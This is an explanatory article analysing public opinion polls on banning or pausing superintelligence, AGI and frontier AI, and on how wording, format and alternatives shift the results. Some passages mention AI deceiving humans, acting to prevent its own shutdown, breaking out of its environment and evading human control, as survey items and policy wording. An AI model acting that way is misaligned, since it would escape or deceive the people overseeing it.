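# Public opinion polls on superintelligence, AGI and frontier AI

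## What the polls ask about and how wording can change an answer

Public opinion polls on advanced AI measure what people think governments and companies should do about powerful AI systems, including ones that don't exist yet. These polls became much more common in spring 2023, after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter urging a pause of at least six months on some large AI projects. Since then, campaign groups, research institutes and news organisations have asked Americans about bans, pauses, slowdowns and safety standards. Most respondents usually favour some kind of restraint, but the size of the majority and exactly what it favours depend heavily on the question, so similar headline figures may measure different things.

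### Superintelligence, AGI and frontier AI

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Pollsters also call it "superhuman" or "smarter-than-human" AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches skilled humans across a wide range of tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time.

AGI and superintelligence are defined relative to human ability, so the thresholds stay fixed as the technology improves. Frontier AI means the most advanced models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in spring 2023 and stopped being one when newer models overtook it. A ban on frontier AI would therefore apply to whatever the leading companies were building at the time, while a ban on superintelligence would not apply to anything until somebody came close to building it.

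Specialists disagree about what counts as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) sets the threshold at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes measuring it with the test batteries psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system that can do nearly any cognitive task humans can do, which is much more than one educated adult can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) reviews competing definitions, including these two, and criticizes most of them.

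Survey wording can blur the terms further. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of attitudes to AI risk and regulation, included an item on banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans", a phrase that combines AGI and superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2025), the non-profit behind the 2023 letter, used the labels "Expert-level" and "Superhuman" AI in its survey for roughly the same two levels.

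### Four parts of a question

As an invented example, a pollster might ask, "Would you support or oppose a ban on developing superintelligence?" The pollster could change the target, the policy, the condition attached to the policy, or the alternative offered. Each version below makes one change to the original question.

| Part changed | New wording |
|---|---|
| Target | Would you support or oppose a ban on developing the most powerful AI models? |
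| Policy | Would you support or oppose a six-month pause on developing superintelligence? |
| Condition | Would you support or oppose a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists prove it safe? |
| Alternative | Which would you prefer: a ban on developing superintelligence, or mandatory safety standards for the companies developing it? |

A person can consistently give different answers to these questions. Someone who uses a chatbot at work may want superintelligence banned but today's models left alone, and someone who finds a ban excessive may accept a six-month delay. Adding "until scientists prove it safe" makes the ban conditional, which can attract both people who want the technology eventually and people who doubt it will ever be proved safe.

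When a poll asks only whether people support or oppose a ban, respondents have to imagine the alternative, and many will picture no rules at all. If the poll also offers safety standards, some supporters of the ban may choose those instead. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory standards whenever they were listed as an option.

### Formats, samples and margins

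An agree/disagree item presents one statement and no rival policy. It is known to be prone to acquiescence, the tendency of some people to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Researchers can partly offset this by including a statement that takes the opposite position. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* measured support for slowing AI with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. One of them opposed government regulation that slows development, and its scores were reversed before averaging. Someone who marked 6 on every statement without reading them would therefore score 6, 6 and 2, an average of 4.7. The same person would average 6 on support for banning advanced AI, because the three statements on that topic were all worded in favour of bans.

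A forced choice makes respondents pick between stated policies, sometimes with a "not sure" option. This prevents them from agreeing with everything, but the result depends on how the pollster describes each side. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Each option combined a pace with a reason for it, so the totals don't show which of the two influenced respondents.

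To isolate the effect of wording, pollsters randomly assign respondents to groups, give each group a different version of the question, and compare the answers. Because assignment is random in this split-sample experiment, wording is the likely cause of any difference too large for chance. Pollsters also split samples to counter order effects. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey by the polling centre that the Associated Press runs with the research organisation NORC, half the sample saw the answer options in reverse order.

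Pollsters draw their samples mainly from two kinds of panel. Anyone can volunteer for an opt-in panel, such as the one run by the commercial polling company YouGov, and the pollster then selects members who together resemble the population. For a probability panel, such as the one AP-NORC uses, the pollster recruits people at random. Either kind of sample ends up with too many of some groups and too few of others, so pollsters weight the answers, counting those from under-represented groups more heavily. CBS News/YouGov (2026) weighted a May poll by gender, age, race and education, among other things. Weighting can only correct for traits the pollster has measured. If people who volunteer for surveys are unusually interested in technology, weighting by age and education may not correct for that.

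The margin of error measures how far a result might be from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 people and p near one half, that is about 3 percentage points. Published margins are often wider because weighting respondents unequally reduces precision. AP-NORC, for example, reports a margin of 4.1 points for 1,036 adults. The margin does not cover errors from question wording or from missing the kinds of people who never join a panel.

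### Why answers may form on the spot

Most people have had little reason to decide what they think about a ban on superintelligence. Respondents without a settled view can still answer, but they will base their answers on the wording of the question, the questions just before it and the options listed. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, a poll by the think tank Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2023) warned that surveys on a subject this complicated and new may pick up "pseudo-opinions". In the same poll, 72% of US adults said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects.

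In an April 2023 YouGov poll, naming a vivid cause of human extinction raised the share of respondents who were concerned about it by 23 points. Early in the questionnaire, 43% said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, from any cause. Later, 66% said the same about nuclear weapons ending the human race, although nuclear weapons are only one way that could happen.

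The format of a question matters as much. In that poll, 44% rated AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity, with no time limit. Elsey and Moss asked about fixed periods the same month, and 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years and 9% within ten. When their respondents had to pick the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% picked AI. The two pollsters used different samples and scales, so the gaps are only rough, but a campaigner that April could have accurately quoted either 44% or 4%.

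### The 2023 pause polls

The polls that followed the open letter are dated, and are now more useful for showing how pollsters changed a question than for showing what Americans thought. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The question began by citing the technology leaders who had signed the letter and their fear of profound risks to society. Of those asked, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it.

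Because that wording gave only one side's case, YouGov ran a split-sample experiment a few days later on 1,000 adult citizens. One group saw the question alone, one saw the original wording, and one saw the original wording plus a reply from critics, who said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that has great economic and social benefits. On 14 April, Rethink Priorities ran its own version, which mentioned "some" technology leaders instead of a thousand and added a short opposing view from others.

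| Poll | Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | Cites the letter's signatories | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Bare question | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Cites the letter's signatories | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Cites signatories and critics | 60% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | "Some" leaders for, others against | 51% | 25% |

(Elsey and Moss quote 58% for the bare question, probably because of rounding.)

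YouGov concluded that wording "seems to have little effect here". The experiment rules out a very large effect but could not have detected a modest one. Three equal groups would hold about 330 people each, so the margin on the difference between two groups would be around 7 points. The results would look much the same whether mentioning the letter's signatories added 5 points of support or none.

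The original question, worded identically in both YouGov polls, drew 69% at the start of April and 61% about a week later. That drop is larger than chance would usually produce, and larger than the gap between any two groups within the experiment. YouGov noted that the first poll came shortly after the letter's release. The second poll also sampled only citizens and placed the pause question after a series of questions about human extinction. Any of these differences could have moved the figure, and since YouGov did not randomise them, the data cannot show which did.

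Rethink Priorities' 51% is even harder to interpret. Its more neutral framing may explain the lower support, as Elsey and Moss suggest, but they also offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose, while YouGov's respondents could only support, oppose or say they were unsure. The neutral answer probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because even among people who took a side, support was 67%, compared with 75% for YouGov's version with the critics. The samples also differed. Rethink Priorities recruited 2,444 adults through Prolific, an online pool of paid research participants, and used a statistical model to project their answers onto the US population.

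Two polls can differ widely even when their questions are worded similarly. In the same study, Elsey and Moss asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and found 70% in favour. Monmouth University had asked a very similar question in January and found 55%. Given that 15-point gap, the 9-point difference between YouGov's 60% and Rethink Priorities' 51% on a pause is weak evidence of a framing effect. Still, supporters of a pause clearly outnumbered opponents under every wording and in both samples.

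Both pollsters asked every respondent about a pause on some kinds of AI work, and neither asked about a pause on AGI or superintelligence, so these polls cannot show whether the name of the target matters. Another comparison hints that it might. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% expected it to do more good than harm, while Elsey and Moss found 48%. Elsey and Moss suggested that Monmouth's phrase may have made people imagine something hostile, but they could not say for certain what caused the gap. Monmouth had also polled earlier, questioned fewer people and offered fewer levels of good and harm to choose from.

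### The mood in late 2026

Recent polls that ask simply about "AI" show a wary public. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September, reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI in the US was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was right. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. In February, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported a similar share, 63%, even though 16% chose a "not sure" option. Offering that option seems to make little difference to the share who think AI is moving too fast.

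The AP-NORC question is about the speed of AI development, so it doesn't show what people want done. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a ban, a licensing system, safety tests, or simply more restraint from the companies. The question also uses the general term "AI" rather than specifying superintelligence or frontier models, so some respondents will have been thinking of chatbots or their jobs.

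The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found much more concern about AI than support for stopping its development. In the poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But when respondents chose among four options for what US companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate the systems' safety. That condition is much easier to meet than proof that the systems are safe.

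## The Future of Life Institute survey: human-level AI compared with superhuman AI

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether people view human-level and superhuman AI differently. It summarises a survey that asked the same people for their views on both Expert-level AI (roughly AGI) and Superhuman AI (roughly superintelligence).

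The full results are in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, interviewed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, reaching them by text message and through panels. The firm weighted the sample to match the national population and reported a margin of error of ±2.2 points. That margin was calculated without adjusting for weighting, so the true margin is probably a little wider.

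### What respondents read

Respondents first read a definition of Expert-level AI as autonomous systems that can pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. The examples included running a research project from start to finish, diagnosing patients as well as a specialist, managing a company's strategy and drafting binding contracts.

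Respondents later read that superhuman AI would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It could make discoveries far beyond the ability of human researchers, outmanoeuvre human organisations (for example, in a military campaign) and design better AI systems.

The descriptions differed in more than the level of ability. Respondents read that critics warn of "significant risks" from Expert-level AI and "extreme risks" from Superhuman AI. Only the Superhuman description added that many AI researchers think the step up from Expert-level AI could take months or even weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement. Other differences may have made Superhuman AI more appealing by comparison. Its promised benefits were "enormous" rather than "many", and only the Expert-level description used the word "autonomous".

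### How much the answers changed

Bryson Gillette labelled people "not bought in" if they said the technology should never be developed, or should be developed only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe. It labelled people "bought in" if they wanted the technology developed through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

| Position | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
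|---|---|---|
| Never develop | 17% | 30% |
| Develop only once proven safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Not bought in (the two rows above combined) | 57% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Bought in | 17% | 16% |

The 7-point gap between 57% and 64% is too large to be sampling error. If the two figures came from separate samples of 2,000, the margin of error on the difference would be 1.96 × √(0.57 × 0.43/2000 + 0.64 × 0.36/2000), or about 3 points. The margin is smaller here because the same people answered both questions, so only those who changed their answer contribute to the gap. Of the people not bought in on Superhuman AI, 18% were ambiguous or bought in on Expert-level AI, which is about 12% of all adults. For a net change of 7 points, about 5% of adults must have changed in the opposite direction. That would put the margin at just under 2 points, before allowing for weighting.

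The larger change was in how firmly people objected. The share saying "never", meaning they wanted a permanent ban, was 13 points higher for Superhuman AI than for Expert-level AI, while the share giving the conditional answer was 6 points lower. Among people who were not bought in, 30% said "never" to Expert-level AI and 47% said it to Superhuman AI. The ambiguous group was also smaller for Superhuman AI, and the bought-in share was almost the same.

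The reasons people gave do not explain the change very well. Depending on the risk, 59% to 64% called it a good reason not to develop Expert-level AI, and 61% to 66% said so for Superhuman AI. The only benefit listed for both, competing with other countries, persuaded 60% for Expert-level AI and 59% for Superhuman AI. The other benefits seemed less persuasive for Superhuman AI, but they differed between the two lists. The most popular reason to develop Expert-level AI was curing diseases, at 83%, and the most popular for Superhuman AI was solving all major scientific challenges, at 67%.

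### Does knowledge make people more opposed?

Bryson Gillette also asked respondents whether AI could do each of 16 things, and grouped the respondents by how many they got right. The groups with higher scores had a larger share of people who were not bought in.

| Knowledge score | Share of adults | Not bought in: Expert-level AI | Not bought in: Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (12–16 correct) | 24% | 71% | 72% |
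| Moderate (8–11) | 61% | 58% | 64% |
| Low (0–7) | 15% | 45% | 49% |

The 71% of high scorers listed as not bought in on Expert-level AI is probably a misprint. The same table lists 20% of them as ambiguous and 18% as bought in, for a total of 109%. Weighting the three groups by size also gives 59% not bought in overall, instead of the published 57%. A figure of 61% would fix both problems. High scorers' opposition would then differ by 11 points between the two technologies, more than any other group's, whereas the printed figures show almost no difference. The 4-point difference among low scorers could be chance, since there were only about 300 of them.

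The score partly measures concern about AI. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can recommend films and cannot feel genuine emotions, but also for saying that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Just under half got the deception item right, and fewer got the shutdown item right. Someone who already fears AI is likely to answer both items correctly, whether or not they have read any of the research. In a separate survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support banning it. The score would therefore tend to rise with opposition even if knowledge had no effect.

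The Future of Life Institute wrote that respondents with more AI knowledge tend to want tighter safeguards, which is true when knowledge is measured by the test score but not when respondents rate their own. Of those not bought in on Expert-level AI, 58% said they had no knowledge of AI or only a basic understanding. Of those bought in, 33% claimed advanced or expert knowledge.

### Problems with the design

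Before giving their verdicts, respondents rated 13 benefits and risks of Expert-level AI and 12 of Superhuman AI. The lists were balanced in number, so they did not obviously favour one side, but the results describe people who had just considered 25 benefits and risks. Voters who read about the subject in a headline may react differently. The lists also add to the differences between the two targets, because human extinction appeared only among the risks of Superhuman AI.

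The Superhuman description always came second in the sequence that Bryson Gillette reported. People who had just considered a system as good as a human expert may have felt that a stronger system called for a stronger answer. Others may have repeated their first answer to seem consistent, which would shrink the gap between the two sets of answers. Showing half the sample the Superhuman description first would have tested whether order mattered.

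Respondents readily agreed with whatever they were offered in another set of questions, which asked them to rate several approaches to "advanced AI" separately rather than choose between them. Slow, heavily regulated development drew 73% support, and an immediate pause until safety is proven drew 64%, so at least 37% of adults must have supported both. Some may have wanted a pause followed by slow development. The answers of low scorers are harder to reconcile. Their two most popular approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause, yet 39% also supported unrestricted development. Among people working in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation was the most popular approach in that group too.

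Acquiescence probably accounts for part of this. The never/only-if-safe question is less susceptible to it because respondents had to pick one position from a range, so its results deserve more weight than the 73% or the 64% for a pause.

### How the institute publicised the results

The institute released the survey alongside its Statement on Superintelligence, a call for a conditional ban. The press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026, reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and that people can control it. That figure combines the 34% who chose a conditional answer with the 30% who said "never". Proof of safety would not necessarily change the second group's minds. Transformer's *Meghan Markle,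 Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the two groups separately and disclosed that the institute donates to Transformer's publisher.

This figure is easy to confuse with the 64% who supported an immediate pause. That question was about "advanced AI", and the pause was one of several approaches that respondents could support at the same time. The numbers match by coincidence, so a campaign that quotes "64%" needs to specify which question it means.

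Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made a much larger claim in Hardin's press release: "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure covers everyone except the 5% who said the technology should be developed "as quickly as possible". It includes the 16% whom Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous, about 11% who were content with normal business processes, and about 4% who fell into none of the groups.

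The Future of Life Institute has a case for its reading. It argues that the leading companies openly say they are racing to build human-level systems and beyond, so "as quickly as possible" best describes what they are doing, and anyone who picked another answer declined to endorse the race. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that no developer had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, but the institute had, and people had found it unacceptable. Both groups in the combined 64% object to companies building superhuman AI now, whatever they would accept later.

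That argument works for the 64% but not for the 95%. People can decline to endorse the fastest option without objecting to a race, and those with no clear view have done neither. "Normal business processes" could also describe competition between companies, which is much of what people mean by a race. The survey supports the claim that nearly two-thirds of adults oppose building superhuman AI under current conditions, and that very few want it built as fast as possible.

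### A similar question a year later

Bryson Gillette returned to the subject in late September 2026 with a survey of 1,000 registered voters. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The survey defined superintelligent AI as AI that outsmarts people at almost everything, such as scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

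The 6-point difference from the 2025 figure does not show that opposition has fallen. In 2026 the firm interviewed registered voters instead of all adults, and asked whether they opposed companies building the technology instead of when, if ever, anyone should develop it. A person who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe counted as "not bought in" in 2025, but might not have called themselves an opponent in 2026. The 2026 question also doesn't measure support for a ban, since someone can oppose what companies are doing without wanting a law against it. Still, a majority objected in both years, despite the different wording.

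### When one question combines AGI and superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute said its survey was, to its knowledge, the first large public one on attitudes to developing AGI and superintelligence. Two years earlier, the Sentience Institute, a research group, had asked about a version of both in a supplement to its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which it gave to 1,099 US adults between May and July 2023. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) reports that 63% of those with an opinion supported banning "artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans".

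Because that phrase combines AGI and superintelligence, the 63% does not measure support for banning either one alone. Responses about other bans in the same survey suggest that the exact technology may not have mattered much to respondents. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports support of 64% for a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI, 70% for a ban on developing sentient AI, 71% for a ban on AI-enhanced humans and 72% for a ban on robot-human hybrids. Support varied by only 9 points across all five bans, although they cover very different technologies.

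One likely reason is that respondents only had to agree with a statement in favour of each ban. In the same survey, 71% were in favour of government regulation that slows AI development when asked about supporting it, but 37% were opposed when asked about opposing it. If the same people had answered consistently, no more than 29% would have been opposed, though this comparison is approximate because each percentage leaves out people with no opinion on that item. If agreement inflated support for the bans by a similar 8 points, the 63% would be nearer 55%.

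AIMS offers a hint that the names bring different things to mind. The survey asked when "AGI" and "superintelligence" would each arrive, deliberately leaving both terms undefined. In 2023, 34% of respondents thought AGI already existed, compared with 24% for superintelligence. The median guess was two years for AGI and five for superintelligence. To people who think AGI is already here, a proposal to ban it may sound like a proposal to ban something people already use. That risk is smaller with "superintelligence" because fewer respondents thought it already existed.

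Expectations looked much the same two years later, in the 2025 survey. This time respondents read definitions first, and 49% expected Expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected Superhuman AI within five.

The AGI question belonged to a one-time supplement, and the published findings from the next AIMS wave concern sentient AI instead. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares a nationally representative sample with a sample from Prolific, the platform Rethink Priorities used for its 2023 pause poll. Both samples answered the same questions in November and December 2024. Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the representative sample and 57% on Prolific, a larger gap than the 7 points between Expert-level and Superhuman AI. Demographic differences such as age and income did not reliably explain the gaps between the samples, so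 ordinary weighting might not remove them.

This makes it risky to compare one firm's poll about AGI with another's about superintelligence. A split-sample experiment that changed only the term would avoid the problem, but no published experiment appears to have done this for "AGI" and "superintelligence". The nearest precedent is an experiment in an older US survey, described in its *Appendix C*, on what the public considers to be AI, automation, machine learning and robotics. None of those four terms distinguishes human-level from superhuman systems.

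## Bans, pauses and safety standards in AI Policy Institute and YouGov polls

In the Future of Life Institute's survey, opposition was 7 points higher for Superhuman AI than for Expert-level AI. Changing the policy, or the alternative offered with it, can shift answers much more. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling group, asked voters about two almost identical temporary bans, each paired with a different alternative. Support was 63% with one alternative and 21% with the other.

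### Polls that offer no alternative

In September 2023, YouGov polled 1,118 US voters for the AI Policy Institute and found that 63% wanted regulation to aim at preventing superintelligence. A ban, a licensing system or a limit on computing power could each serve that aim, so the figure doesn't measure support for any one of them. It also doesn't measure opposition to AGI, which is a lower threshold than superintelligence.

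YouGov asked about more specific measures in January 2025, when it polled 2,344 UK adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. According to ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), 60% supported prohibiting AI that could become smarter than humans. Support was higher for prohibiting AI capable of specific dangerous behaviours, namely repeatedly improving itself (63%) or breaking out of the environment it runs in (75%).

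In the same poll, 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", 13 points more than supported the ban on smarter-than-human AI. Some of them may have wanted development to slow down rather than stop, which could explain the difference.

The most popular measure, with 87% support, would require developers to prove their systems safe before release. Support was 27 points higher than for the ban, although in practice the requirement might stop as much. If nobody can prove that a smarter-than-human system is safe, such a law would keep it off the market, though a company could still build one and use it internally. Some people may have preferred the safety requirement because they expected companies to meet it, and others may have found it more reasonable than a prohibition.

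### The same ban against two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. It reported a margin of error of ±4.2 points, about the same as for a simple random sample of 545 people. The institute says that YouGov re-ran some of its questions in 2023 and got similar results. This offers some reassurance about the panels, but it can't reveal problems with the questions because YouGov used identical wording.

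Three of the questions were forced choices between approaches to regulation. The full wording is in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026):

- **No regulation:** AI systems would face no regulatory requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
- **Regulatory guardrails:** Companies would have to implement safety measures and security standards for their most advanced models, including guardrails to prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control.
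- **Ban:** Building systems more powerful than those that now exist would be illegal "for the time being", until more research had proved them safe.

Voters preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. When the choice was between guardrails and the ban, they preferred guardrails by 66% to 21%, so support for the ban was 42 points lower than when the alternative was no regulation.

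The wording of the ban was almost identical in both questions. It required proof that "these systems" would be safe when the alternative was no regulation, and that "these more powerful models" would be safe when the alternative was guardrails. That small change could hardly explain a 42-point drop. The ban also moved from second to first on the list, which might have shifted a few answers. Sampling error is not a plausible explanation either, since the margin of error on a change like this is at most about 7 points, even after allowing for weighting.

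The toplines mark no subsample for these questions, so apparently every respondent answered all three. If so, at least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over guardrails. The pattern held in every party, although Democrats favoured the ban more in both comparisons.

| Support for the ban | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
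| AI ban, against no regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
| AI ban, against guardrails | 21% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| Local data-centre ban, against no AI-specific rules | 57% | 63% | 49% | 59% |
| Local data-centre ban, against AI guardrails | 38% | 44% | 29% | 41% |

The simplest explanation is that many voters wanted protection from dangerous AI and chose whichever option provided it. The ban was the only such option when the alternative was no regulation, but when the alternative was guardrails, those also offered protection, without halting development.

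### Data centres as a cleaner comparison

The last two rows of the table are from questions on whether companies should be allowed to build new data centres in the respondent's community. The ban was worded the same way each time, so the change from 57% to 38% is clearer evidence that support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. The comparison still isn't perfect, because the ban again moved from the second option to the first, and the institute did not randomly assign voters to the two versions.

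The guardrails in this question were also broader, covering transparency rules and job protections, such as retraining for workers, as well as safety and security requirements. The 19-point fall shows the effect of the whole package, and some voters may have cared more about jobs than about safety.

Support for the data-centre ban fell by less than half as much as support for the AI ban. One likely reason is that people object to data centres over problems such as noise, electricity prices and water use, which AI guardrails like a rule about bioweapons don't address. The guardrails and the ban on more powerful AI are both meant to make AI safer, so one can easily substitute for the other.

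The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) overstates the result by claiming "majority support" for a data centre with guardrails. Only a plurality preferred that option to a ban, by 47% to 38%, and Democrats split evenly, at 44% each. A large majority did prefer the regulated data centre to an unregulated one, by 73% to 6%.

### Why 82% and 21% do not contradict each other

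Earlier in the same survey, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether companies should hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. Campaigners for a conditional ban could cite this as overwhelming support, and opponents could cite the 21% who chose such a ban later in the survey. Both figures are accurate, but they come from questions that differ in almost every respect.

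| Part of the question | 82% agreed | 21% chose the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Target | AI smarter than humans | Any AI more powerful than today's |
| Policy | Companies "should not build" it | Building it would be illegal |
| Condition | Companies can demonstrate control | Research proves the systems safe |
| Format | Agree/disagree | Forced choice |
| Alternative | None | Mandatory guardrails |

A ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would block the next model from every leading company, even one that was only slightly better at writing code. Someone could oppose that ban and still want companies not to build AI smarter than humans.

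The guardrails option would also have appealed to many of the people who had agreed with the statement, because it included a similar requirement that companies prevent their models from evading human control. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 48% of voters agreed with the statement and then chose guardrails over the ban (82% plus 66%, minus 100%). These voters could reasonably have seen their two answers as expressing the same view.

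Respondents' tendency to agree with survey statements may have raised the 82% somewhat. The statement was one of three in a row about controlling AI, all worded in favour of more control, and 84% and 86% agreed with the other two. The one just before it said there was "a serious risk of losing control" of more powerful systems. Still, so few voters disagreed that a majority would probably have agreed even if the wording had been more neutral.

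AP-NORC, which doesn't campaign on AI, found similar concern in its September survey. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so the ratings don't show what they would give up to keep AI under human control.

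### Do voters want safeguards instead of a ban?

The AI Policy Institute interprets respondents' preference for a ban over no regulation as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". Its executive director, Daniel Colson, had drawn a similar conclusion from other polling. Todayville quotes him as telling *Time* that people see giving industry free rein as risky but that "stopping AI development is not seen as an option", so they want a third way.

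Another AI Policy Institute poll gave voters four approaches, ranging from pausing the technology as a whole to letting companies develop it freely. *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* reports that 80% chose mandatory standards. This supports Colson's view, because voters could have chosen a pause or free development instead. But under these standards, companies could release new models only after a government oversight board had certified that they properly accounted for extreme risks. That is a conditional ban on release, so the result doesn't show that voters reject every kind of prohibition.

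In the June survey, guardrails also had the advantage of being the middle option. Most people who want no regulation will prefer guardrails to a ban, and most who want a ban will prefer guardrails to no regulation, so guardrails can win both comparisons even if many of the people choosing them would rather have something else. Since 8% of voters preferred no regulation to guardrails, up to 8 points of the 66% who chose guardrails over the ban may have come from people who wanted no rules.

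The results can also give a rough idea of voters' second choices. This estimate assumes that everyone who preferred the ban to guardrails also preferred it to no regulation, and that everyone who preferred no regulation to guardrails also preferred it to the ban. The remaining voters, about 71%, either liked guardrails best or were unsure about them. Given a choice between the ban and no regulation, about 42% of all voters were in this group and chose the ban, while about 9% were in it and chose no regulation. On these assumptions, many more people had the ban as their second choice than as their first.

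#### How the options were described

The AI Policy Institute reports that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". But in the published wording, none of the three options mentions a cost, such as slower medical research or a lost lead over China. The guardrails option names two specific dangers it would prevent, while the only benefit given for the ban is that systems would be proved safe. This may have made guardrails look more practical.

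The question is also worded as if the guardrails would work, so a voter who took it at face value was choosing between a ban and a reliable way to prevent the same danger without one. But much of the case for a ban on superintelligence rests on the claim that nobody yet knows how to control such a system. The institute's own report calls human control "an unsolved problem" in its summary of the case for regulation. Voters might choose differently if the question mentioned that experts disagree about whether reliable guardrails are possible.

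The institute's report calls the ban "explicitly temporary" when discussing its win over no regulation, but uses the less favourable "an outright ban" when discussing its loss to guardrails. The ban was conditional in both questions, so the 21% does not measure support for a permanent ban.

#### Why voters might want both

A person can support both mandatory standards for today's models and a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe. The two policies cover different systems, and a legislature could pass both. Respondents who want both can't say so in the AI Policy Institute's forced-choice question, which lets them pick only one.

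Other polls suggest that the position is common. In ControlAI's survey, at least 47% of Britons supported both the ban on smarter-than-human AI and the safety regime, assuming all respondents answered both questions. The Future of Life Institute found that at least 37% of US adults supported both heavy regulation and an immediate pause. Both surveys asked about each policy separately, which makes it easy to support all of them, so these figures don't measure how strongly people want the combination.

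A forced choice, by contrast, shows which policy voters would put first. The AI Policy Institute can fairly argue that this matters more than a list of every policy they favor, because governments have limited time and political support. Its result is good evidence that most voters would put guardrails ahead of a ban on all more powerful AI systems, but much weaker evidence that they would oppose a narrower ban once the guardrails were in place.

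#### The missing test

The survey did not offer a choice between a ban on superintelligence and mandatory standards. To test whether the ban's broad target reduced support for it, a pollster could give one group the institute's question and another group a version that replaced "systems more powerful than those currently in existence" with a definition of superintelligence. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of about 4 points would be larger than chance alone would usually produce, before allowing for weighting. A third group could be allowed to choose both policies.

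Based on the Future of Life Institute's results, changing the ban's target to superintelligence might not be enough to reverse the outcome. If the change added the 7 points that separated Superhuman from Expert-level AI in those results, support for the ban would rise from 21% to 28%. But superintelligence is much further from today's models than from human-level AI, so the effect could be considerably larger.

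### Slowing AI without stopping it

Three months after the AI Policy Institute's survey, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but there was optimism about scientific advances.

This fits the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters who have a moderate option tend to prefer it to a halt. CBS News is a useful check because it doesn't campaign for AI regulation. But the poll's conclusion is about AI development in general, and stopping all of it would go much further than banning superintelligence. Someone can consistently want AI progress to continue more slowly and to stop before it reaches superintelligence.

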